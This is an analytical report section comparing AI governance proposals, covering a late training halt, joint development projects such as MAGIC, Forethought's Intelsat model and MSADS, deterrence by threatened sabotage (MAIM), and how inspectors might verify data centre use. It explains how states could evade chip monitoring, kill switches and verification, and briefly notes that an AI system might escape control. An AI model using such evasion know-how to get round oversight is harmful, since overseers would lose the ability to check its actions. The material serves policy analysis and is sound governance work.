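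The 16-chip limit offers little protection against such models. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A cluster that would need five years to train a model at the legal limit could run a much more powerful one immediately, if its owner had the weights.

Supporters can answer that a late halt would still prevent the next, more dangerous generation. The draft also includes some provisions that a late halt would need. Its research ban applies whatever tools companies use, so they could not avoid it by giving the work to an AI system. Monitors could order chips switched off if they couldn't tell what a model was doing. Companies already screen some conversations for signs that a user wants to make a biological weapon, and governments could require similar checks for AI research.

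These measures would be harder to apply than a limit on training. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies' current screening catches everything, or whether it would work as well on more capable models. Switching off the chips would also end services that people and businesses use every day, which the draft was meant to preserve. Governments could restrict models whose weights only companies hold, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

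A treaty signed in late 2026 would therefore need controls on inference, at least for the most capable models, and would lose part of its advantage over allowing development under inspection. Inspectors could still check for new large training runs as MIRI proposed.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to reach a halt in stages. They suggest a joint declaration, secure channels between officials, advance notice of large training runs and trials of verification methods before any binding limit. The US–China incident channel resembles one of these early steps. If companies keep training larger models while the two governments work through the remaining steps, the eventual treaty will have to control more capable existing models than MIRI had in mind.

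## A single international development project

Some advocates think governments should build advanced AI together in one institution, rather than race to build it or ban it for decades. An exclusive project would come with a ban on the same work everywhere else. A non-exclusive project would be one more laboratory, jointly funded, and anyone, including its members, could still build a rival system.

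### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

The exclusive version goes back to 1946. That January, a US government committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. The consultants first looked for an inspection system that would work. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail as long as governments ran their own uranium plants.

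Their main technical reason was that making power and making bombs share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to work out the purpose of lawful activities. A single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, about as many as the IAEA now has for the whole world. They would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of scientists, which people in any country would resent. Few able engineers would want a job looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they watched, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

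The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control all uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. It would license governments and companies to do safer work, such as running small research reactors. The document became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

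International ownership would make inspection easier. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would not have to prove a motive, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They would still have to survey the world for hidden mines.

Any country that hosted one of the Authority's plants could seize it. The consultants thought international guards could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. They preferred to spread the plants among nations, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. A seizure would also give other states an obvious warning, a year or more before the host could make enough bombs to influence a war.

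### The dispute over the veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he added penalties for violations such as seizing a plant, and insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. He estimated that a state could use a seized plant to build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought this left no time for long debates.

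The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported by telegram that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Only the United States had any. Gromyko wanted it to give them up first, but Baruch had offered to stop making them only once controls and penalties were working.

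The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates had privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Time's *The Inflexibles* argued that a state willing to commit a major violation would probably also refuse its punishment, whatever it had signed. Abolishing the veto would let a majority condemn a great power, but somebody would still have to make that power comply. The consultants' plan depended less on punishment, because the other states would have time to react and plants of their own.

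### Why a "CERN for AI" leaves rivals free to race

Many current proposals for joint development are named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. "CERN for AI" can mean an institute that tests other people's models, a pool of chips for European researchers, or a public laboratory that builds advanced models.

No treaty stops other countries from building a particle collider as large as CERN's. They have not built one because it would be very expensive and earn nothing. Advanced AI does earn money, and companies already own the data centres to build it, so a joint laboratory would enter a race already under way. Its members could use what they learned there in their own national projects without breaking any promise. Such a laboratory might do valuable safety research or give smaller countries access to good models, but it would not restrain AI development elsewhere.

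*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests leaving development to companies and encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do.) It argues that this would be more practical than an international project if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would receive part of the profits, which would give them a reason to want the company to succeed. Their governments could still run secret projects unless a separate agreement forbade them.

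An exclusive project forbids rival projects, so a state can defect by running one, and the project has to be able to detect it. If a member declares most of its chips and hides 100,000, the project's staff will see only the declared ones. The project therefore needs the same chip registers, factory monitors, informants and challenge inspections as a training ban. Its advantage over a ban is that its engineers keep working on the newest methods, so they have a better idea of what a hidden project might look like.

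### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) apply exclusive ownership to AI. Their consortium would be the only body allowed to train models above about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's draft treaty. Its scientists would work at a guarded site with no internet connection. They would first try to build a provably safe model about as capable as GPT-4, and move on to more capable ones only if they succeeded. Members would share the results, beginning with scientific advances such as new medical treatments.

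Members would order cloud companies to block large training runs outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues say this needs no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already measure how much computing their customers use. This approach would catch a start-up that rents its chips but not a government with its own data centre. For governments, the proposal relies on members verifying one another's compliance and, later, on a chip directory and export controls. *Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC with a global compute cap, makes the consortium itself responsible for preventing illegal development.

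MAGIC would keep the chips and model weights at its own site. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so it is unclear who could order the scientists to stop or to continue. The only protection they propose against seizure by the host country is to choose a neutral one. They suggest Singapore because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China. Singapore may be less tempted than a great power to take over the project, but it could not defend the site against one.

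### A project modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone, but chose to share ownership with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the founders reached an agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the law authorising the project. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5%, so it had to win over some European members. In return for these favourable terms, it agreed to renegotiate later, and from 1973 its vote was capped at 40%.

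Intelsat shows that the United States has been willing to share control of a strategic technology when it expected to benefit. It is weaker evidence about defection, because a rival satellite network would have taken customers and influence from Intelsat but would not have endangered its members. The study leaves enforcement to future work, including whether anyone could hold a member to its promises once that member had a decisive lead.

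Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, turns the model into a draft treaty. Five of the nine founders are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip industry depends on them. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

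Members vote in proportion to their shares. The United States gets 52% of the shares, the other eight founders get 15% between them, and countries that follow the rules get 10%. The remaining 23% is for sale to new members, including companies, though companies cannot vote. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of five other founders, so any four of them could block a major decision.

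The draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote and leaves out the founders' agreement. This omission could let the United States make even major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of them. Fixing the American vote at 52% in the treaty would prevent this.

Half the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Every founding country's leader would have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders. Nobody could unlock the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over once AGI exists. However, the two-thirds rule would also let six of the other eight founders unlock the weights without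 American consent, which the United States might well refuse to accept.

This project is less exclusive than MAGIC. Members could train models of up to 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, which is a thousand times MAGIC's limit and about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Above that, they would need the project's approval and have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research. A large private industry would therefore continue, and inspectors would have to check how it used its chips.

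### The pooled-compute organisation in MSADS

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal, would pool the chips that run advanced models as well as those that train them. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather most frontier compute at one or a few supervised sites, starting with existing large data centres. Governments would use its models on its chips, for approved purposes and under its supervision. They would share any resulting technology and later regain control of more chips.

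The proposed IOCCR is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a joint authority in 1952. The IOCCR would have a similarly strong executive that could act quickly, a parliament that could dismiss it, and a council of governments to restrain it. A large enough minority of members could order a pause in development even if the executive objected.

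A member that broke the rules would first lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Members would also have remote off-switches for the chips, which around 30% of members could trigger together. That figure is only illustrative and could be above 50%. If the switches failed, a state could attack the site, so the organisation would build it far from cities.

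### Does pooling make cheating easier to catch?

MSADS claims that a single international project would be easier to monitor and enforce than red lines, an IAEA for AI or a moratorium. It argues that a cheater under those agreements could use better algorithms and spread training over many sites, and so work with fewer chips in less conspicuous places. It also cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence services did not realise how large it was until defectors told them.

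A government could hide chips from the IOCCR in the same way. The organisation would track new chips much as Belfield's agency and MIRI's coalition would, and would be just as likely to miss chips a state had already diverted. The author estimates that algorithmic progress lets developers get about ten times as much out of the same chips each year. If that continued, a project that needs 10,000 hidden chips today would need only ten in three years. Like MIRI's coalition, the IOCCR would have to keep lowering its limit on outside compute.

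Pooling has a clearer advantage in monitoring declared compute. The IOCCR's own staff would supervise the work rather than infer from sensors what a private operator was doing. A government that wanted to misuse the chips would have to deceive or recruit staff from rival states.

A hidden project would also be far behind an organisation with most of the world's compute, which reduces what a state can gain by cheating. But this lead shrinks when the organisation pauses, and its members would be in the same position as Gan's leader, waiting while somebody else catches up.

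The enforcement rules have strengths. A violator in the IOCCR would need the support of more than 70% of the members to keep its chips on, whereas a single permanent member can block action by the UN Security Council. Losing access to the pooled models would also hurt a violator immediately, while a refusal to sell it new chips might take years to have an effect. However, the low threshold for a shutdown would let a minority with an unrelated grievance cut off everyone's AI services.

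All these penalties work through chips and models that the organisation controls, or through switches it has installed, so a state with enough undeclared chips could escape them. Other members would then have to rely on national intelligence to find the hidden project and on force to stop it. The paper's claim is therefore convincing for declared compute but not for covert projects, which were the main reason for rejecting the rival frameworks.

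### Leaks from insiders

Scientists from rival countries who work side by side can see whether the project is following its rules, but they can also take what they learn home. Acheson's committee worried about this in 1946. Barnard and colleagues report that the committee estimated the information needed just to discuss the plan might save another country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

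MAGIC's scientists would each know only part of the work. They would undergo background checks, risk prison for leaking and be barred from similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that even 130,000 people can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. He had come with an allied delegation, as much of an international project's staff would.

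Leaks of safety research could also be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same abilities out of a smaller model. Scientists in the project could use it to rely less on large systems that nobody understands, but if it leaked, someone could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful.

One proposal is to let every country join the ban on outside training but admit only a few to the most sensitive research. Forethought's Intelsat study similarly considers giving full technical access to a small group of founders. This would reduce leaks, but governments outside the group would have to trust those inside it. Members could instead let everyone see how much compute each training run uses while keeping the methods secret. The 1946 consultants would have objected that inspectors must know as much about the work as the people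 doing it.

An exclusive project limits what a thief can do with a stolen training method, because large training runs elsewhere are illegal and need many chips. Stolen weights are more dangerous, because a thief could run the model on a small cluster.

### If the host seizes the site

A country that seized a data centre with a finished model inside could use the model the same day, whereas one that seized a uranium plant in 1946 would still have needed about a year to make bombs. The other members would notice the data centre's seizure at once, so the outcome would depend on whether they could shut the site down before the host's engineers disconnected it.

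Forethought's kill switches would be fast enough if they worked. But a host could block a shutdown signal by cutting the cables. A safer design would stop the chips whenever they no longer received permission to run, as in Plan A. With that design, a technical fault or one hostile government withholding its permission could stop the whole project.

Dividing the encrypted weights protects stored copies, but chips need the weights in usable form to run a model. A host with soldiers in the building and skilled engineers might be able to copy them from working machines, unless the hardware could resist such an attack.

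Pooling also gives the host country more compute to seize. Forethought wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that its members can slow down at dangerous moments. If the project's stock of chips grew in proportion, the half in the United States would provide 1.5 to 5 times as much compute as the largest run without the project. If the project used a single site, as in MAGIC, all of its compute would be in the host country.

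Spreading the chips among rival hosts, as the consultants proposed for uranium plants, would reduce the advantage of seizing them. If the United States and China each held half and both seized their share, neither would gain much of a lead over the other. But they would be back in a race, each with a large data centre and everything learned in the joint project. The balance between them would not help much if the main danger is that either of them might lose control of its AI.

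### Who controls the project?

Even if no host seized it, the project could give its leaders enormous power, because they would control the only AI of its kind and companies and voters would have no alternative. Hausenloy and colleagues add that one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several with different ideas. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although it would be harder to secure.

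Forethought replies that a project run only by the United States could be worse, because several democracies would insist on checks against one another, each fearing that it would lose control to the rest. MSADS would limit the IOCCR's use of advanced AI to a few purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences against its misuse. It also argues that without the IOCCR, competition would concentrate power in whichever states and companies had the most chips. Both replies assume that somebody will build these systems soon, whereas under a successful ban there would be no such system for anyone to control.

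As in Plan A, shared benefits would give countries something to lose by defecting. Forethought's proposal would offer countries outside the project a share of the profits, access to its models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. In return, they would have to accept the same limit on training as members. Countries that refused would be cut off from all AI-related trade.

These terms are least attractive to China, the country whose participation matters most. Forethought would let China buy shares but leaves it out of the founding group, because it assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. China would join an institution in which the United States makes most of the decisions and hosts half the chips. In 1946 the Soviet Union turned down a plan that would have left it without a veto, and it tested its own atomic bomb three years later.

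## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that, unlike every binding proposal so far, does not require the United States and China to sign an agreement. They expect each great power to watch its rivals' AI projects through national intelligence and to threaten to disable any project that might let its owner dominate the other powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

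The paper predicts that states will behave this way and recommends that governments make the resulting standoff more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning for critics. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. They would also suffer if it lost control of its AI. Sabotage might therefore look less dangerous to them than waiting.

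They would most want to stop an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development with full autonomy. Companies that only use AI to help human researchers have not reached that point.

The threatened response escalates in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to stop before the next one.

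Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to keep threatened sabotage from escalating. Governments would say in advance which projects they would treat as a threat. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also leave the data centres unfortified, which the paper compares to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections would help a government tell whether a data centre was being used in a bid for dominance or to run a chatbot, and shared off-switches would let it stop a project without an attack.

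### The case for relying on threats

Members of a treaty have to define a breach, prove it and agree on a response, and they can stall at any of these steps. Under MAIM, a government that is frightened enough by a rival's AI project can sabotage it. The government doesn't need an international agency, a vote or trust in the rival, and the rival cannot veto the sabotage.

MAIM also covers the forms of defection that treaties handle worst. A state can't withdraw from it, and refusing to sign a treaty doesn't protect a state from sabotage. Even a country far behind in AI can threaten sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia has no hope of competing.

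Advanced AI is also currently vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it depends on billions of dollars of hardware in enormous, hot buildings, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money and slow it down in the race.

They also see deterrence as a route to an agreement. Wary governments are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. A government that knows its data centres are at risk may prefer to open them to inspectors.

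### Can a state see that a rival is close?

A state that relies on spies can see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. Jason Ross Arnold describes both mistakes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late.

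The second mistake is easy to make because satellites can detect data centres but not algorithms. Arnold's example is R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less hardware than comparable American models, and senior US officials said it had surprised them.

Arnold also thinks that China can watch American laboratories more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits. If so, it is doubtful that deterrence under MAIM would be mutual. The United States would face a credible threat of timely sabotage, while China might expect its own project to go unnoticed.

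How much warning a state needs depends on how fast a recursion would go. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the recursion starts. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, warns that a recursion could be too fast for rivals to identify and respond to. Which view is right may depend on when the recursion starts. As Davidson's figures for Plan A showed, an intelligence explosion gets faster as the world's stock of chips grows, so rivals who could respond in time today might not be able to later.

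Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But a treaty would at least provide for inspectors, while MAIM in its basic form leaves each government to rely on its existing intelligence services.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats will force rivals to admit inspectors. According to MIRI's essay, this is circular, because a state can't make the threat unless it can tell when the rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

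### Is the threshold clear?

One example of a red line, from Hendrycks, is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But a company can get there gradually. Each month it might let AI systems choose a few more experiments and check fewer of the results itself, so no single month would clearly justify an attack. Better general programming skills also make a model better at AI research, so a company could approach the line without intending to.

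A rival also has to judge how far behind it is. If China stayed nearly level with the United States throughout, American superintelligence would not let the United States dominate China, so China would have little reason to attack. Chinese leaders would therefore need a good estimate of their own country's progress as well as America's.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its drones, but is probably more cautious because of the risk.

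Those examples are weaker than they look because everyone can see a blackout or a drone crossing a border, and only the response is uncertain. With AI, the two governments may disagree about whether anything has happened, so a state could be attacked for work it honestly thought was allowed.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival would learn from small early attacks that it had gone too far, and that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. These claims can't both be true of the same attack. An engineer who mistakes sabotage for a hardware fault will repair it and carry on, and the government will not learn that anybody objected.

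MIRI's essay proposes drawing the line earlier, at something countable, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. This would make violations much easier to see, but it would also mean threatening a country over what it now regards as ordinary industry and giving up much of the AI development that MAIM was supposed to allow.

### Would sabotage delay the project long enough?

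Past sabotage suggests that partial damage is likely. According to MIRI's essay, the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The Grok 4-sized training run calculated earlier would take 100,000 H100s about 145 days. If a saboteur disabled 11% of the chips on the first day, the run would take about 18 days longer. To delay it by six months, the saboteur would have to disable more than half of the chips and prevent their replacement.

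Developers can also save copies of a partly trained model and return to the last good one. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he never saw it stop AI development, though he cautions that the sample is small.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the US research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage count only the few data centres large enough for the most advanced work. Their count is more reasonable if a rival has to stop one training run, but Mazarr's is more reasonable if it has to keep a whole industry from starting another.

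In an earlier RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue that the threat gives a state little incentive to obey, because it loses its project whether it complies or is sabotaged. In the deterrence formula, *L* is then little more than the wasted investment. If the prize is worth nine times that investment, successful sabotage must be at least 90% likely to deter the state. Even if the rival has an 80% chance each of noticing in time, deciding to attack and succeeding, the overall chance is only 51%.

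Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race, because that government would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer research methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. This is plausible, but it means that sabotage would slow and steer a race rather than deter it. To raise *L* further, rivals would have to threaten things the target values more than its AI project, which would increase the risk of war.

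### Would the target treat it as an act of war?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doubt that China would dare to carry out the threat. They note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. Because AI data centres also serve the ordinary economy and the armed forces, the US might interpret an attack on them as much broader than China intended.

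Rehman and colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the United States, China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

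A state could also deter its rivals from sabotage by convincing them that it would retaliate severely. MAIM therefore works only if a government fears a rival's AI enough to risk war, and the rival would give up the AI to avoid one.

Delaney estimated the probability of each step in this chain, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American development by at least six months. If such attacks happen, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and he had already published criticism of MAIM. Still, a 25% chance is high enough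 to take seriously, though too low to rely on as the main protection against a catastrophe.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and doubt that sabotage meets any of them reliably.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A missile launch | Gradual progress in AI research |
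| Visible warning | Sensors detect missiles in flight | Spies must judge work inside laboratories |
| Known attacker | Usually obvious | Clear for a missile strike, less so for covert sabotage |
| Ability to respond survives | Very likely | Unknown if the rival gains advanced AI |
| Response does its work | Near-certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |
| Weapon stays under control | It does nothing until someone launches it | An AI system might escape control |
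| Both sides know the rules | Long established | Few governments have accepted them |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong test, because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to act before one. A saboteur does not need to survive a first strike or know who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states have something better.

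The objection rules out some of the differences in the table but highlights a more serious one. Under MAD, a government that receives an ambiguous warning can wait, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that waits may find that its rival has become too strong to stop. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to speed up its AI development or to attack the would-be saboteur first. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first.

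The stakes depend partly on whether AI can defeat nuclear weapons. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if it can't, the winner of the race will not rule the world. The losers would then have much less reason to risk war over a data centre. If AI can defeat nuclear weapons, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about how AI will transform deterrence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will.

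He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect their data centres by dispersing and hardening them. Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. This advice is the opposite of MAIM's, which is to leave AI projects vulnerable deliberately. It also makes one of MAIM's signals less reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja would see belligerent intent in a rival that fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate, but a government that followed RAND's advice might fortify its projects simply because it feared an attack.

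Vulnerability may also conflict with another aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney suggests that governments that want MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects. But a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter easily may be easier for criminals to enter too.

### Off-switches and the multi-sovereign version

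A shared off-switch would remove some of these dangers. Using it would kill nobody, and a government that used it by mistake could turn the chips back on, so the threat to use it would be more believable than a threat to bomb a data centre.

An instant switch would also save the two months needed to act in the version of Gan's scenario where the response took 13 months and came a month too late. But a covert project would avoid chips that have the switch. An owner must also agree to install the switch and not tamper with it, so this version of MAIM needs much of the cooperation that the basic version doesn't. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

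MSADS, the proposal for a pooled-compute organisation, relies on such switches for enforcement. Under its "multi-sovereign" version of MAIM, the organisation and its member states would have separate powers to halt the shared project. If one government captured the organisation, the others could still turn off its chips. Small countries would have some power even without long-range missiles, and a few friendly governments could not protect a dangerous project by refusing to act.

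A group vote also reduces the risk of halting a safe project by mistake. Suppose ten states judge a project independently, each with a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If any one of them can halt the project alone, as in basic MAIM, the chance of a mistaken halt is about 65%. If three must agree, which matches the 30% threshold that MSADS uses as an illustration, the chance falls to about 7%. The group would still miss few dangerous projects. Even if each state had only a 50% chance of recognising the danger, at least three would do so about 95% of the time. Real governments share intelligence and copy each other's errors, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

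MSADS gives up part of this benefit by letting any capable state attack the site as a last resort, partly in case the organisation itself becomes the threat.

The author would also use threats to help create the organisation. France, Britain and other European countries would announce, in deliberately vague terms, which AI developments might lead them to intervene, and would offer cooperation as the alternative. They would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and use missile strikes only as a last resort. The author expects France would probably not act on such a policy until AI systems were already doing a substantial share of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. One risk is that the United States or China would respond by hiding and fortifying its projects, which would weaken both the threat and the later organisation.

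### Sabotage alone or behind a treaty

MIRI's draft halt treaty also allows members to sabotage a forbidden project, and the attack may be the same as under MAIM. But the treaty allows it only after a violation, and normally only after milder measures have failed.

Under a treaty, an unregistered cluster or a training run above the limit can be the trigger for sabotage. A government can show other states the evidence, and the accused state has already agreed that the activity is forbidden. Under MAIM alone, the attacker has to persuade other states that a rival's lawful research was about to become intolerable, probably without revealing how its spies found out.

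The treaty also gives states something to lose besides the project. A government that complies knows that inspectors are holding its rivals to the same limits, and it loses that assurance if it cheats. This raises *L* without a threat to bomb anything else. Under MAIM alone, a government that stops has no such assurance. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects, and that the United States would be more willing to back down if China did. But each would then want proof that the other had stopped, which a verification agreement is meant to provide.

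A saboteur also has fewer targets if inspectors are already watching the declared data centres, because only the hidden site needs disabling, although somebody must first find it. That advantage disappears in an open breach. If a great power expelled the inspectors and restarted training in all its declared data centres, its rivals would face the long list of targets that Mazarr describes and the same risk of war.

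## Can the use of known data centres be verified?

Inspectors who have counted every declared chip still have to find out what the chips are doing. How much they need to know depends on the agreement. Under a ban on large training runs, they look for one kind of job. Under Plan A, they have to account for nearly everything the chips do. (Chips that a state never declared are a separate problem, because nobody can attach a sensor to a machine they haven't found.)

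### What an inspector has to establish

Suppose an operator reports that a data centre with 100,000 H100s spent all of March answering customers' questions. An inspector has to check whether the chips did this work, whether they also did something else, and whether the reported work was within the rules. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate questions because an operator can cheat on any of them. It could report a training run as answering customers' questions, or leave the run out of its report. It could also report truthfully that it released a model without a required safety test, and hope that the inspector misses the violation.

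A sensible violator will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect a false description 95% of the time but an omitted run only 20% of the time, their chance of catching a planned violation is about 20%.

Experts disagree about how close this kind of verification is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in June 2025 that it is possible now, or will soon be, to verify how much compute a party uses and how it divides that compute between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart, who assume the cheater is a well-resourced government, say it is difficult to verify even that known chips are not being used for a large training run.

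Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Inspectors could rely on security features inside the chips, taps on the network, or physical sensors such as power meters. They could also learn about violations from whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

### Records made by the chips themselves

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make a chip sign a record of every job, stating which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data that neither shows the other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

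This layer gives the most precise information, because the chip handles the actual code and data, which inspectors using any other layer have to infer from outside. But the inspector has to trust a chip that the suspected cheat owns and may also have designed. The record of such features is poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

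In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would also have to trust records signed by chips from the other's industry. One way to avoid this is to enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate, openly designed security processor. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. By summer 2026, a reviewer of Plan A's verification methods had found little progress beyond the original proposal.

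### Taps on the network

Inspectors can monitor a data centre's cables instead of having to trust its AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would sit between a data centre and the outside world.

1. Guards, cameras and inspections make sure that all traffic in and out of the data centre passes through the gateway.
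2. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can reconstruct the data.
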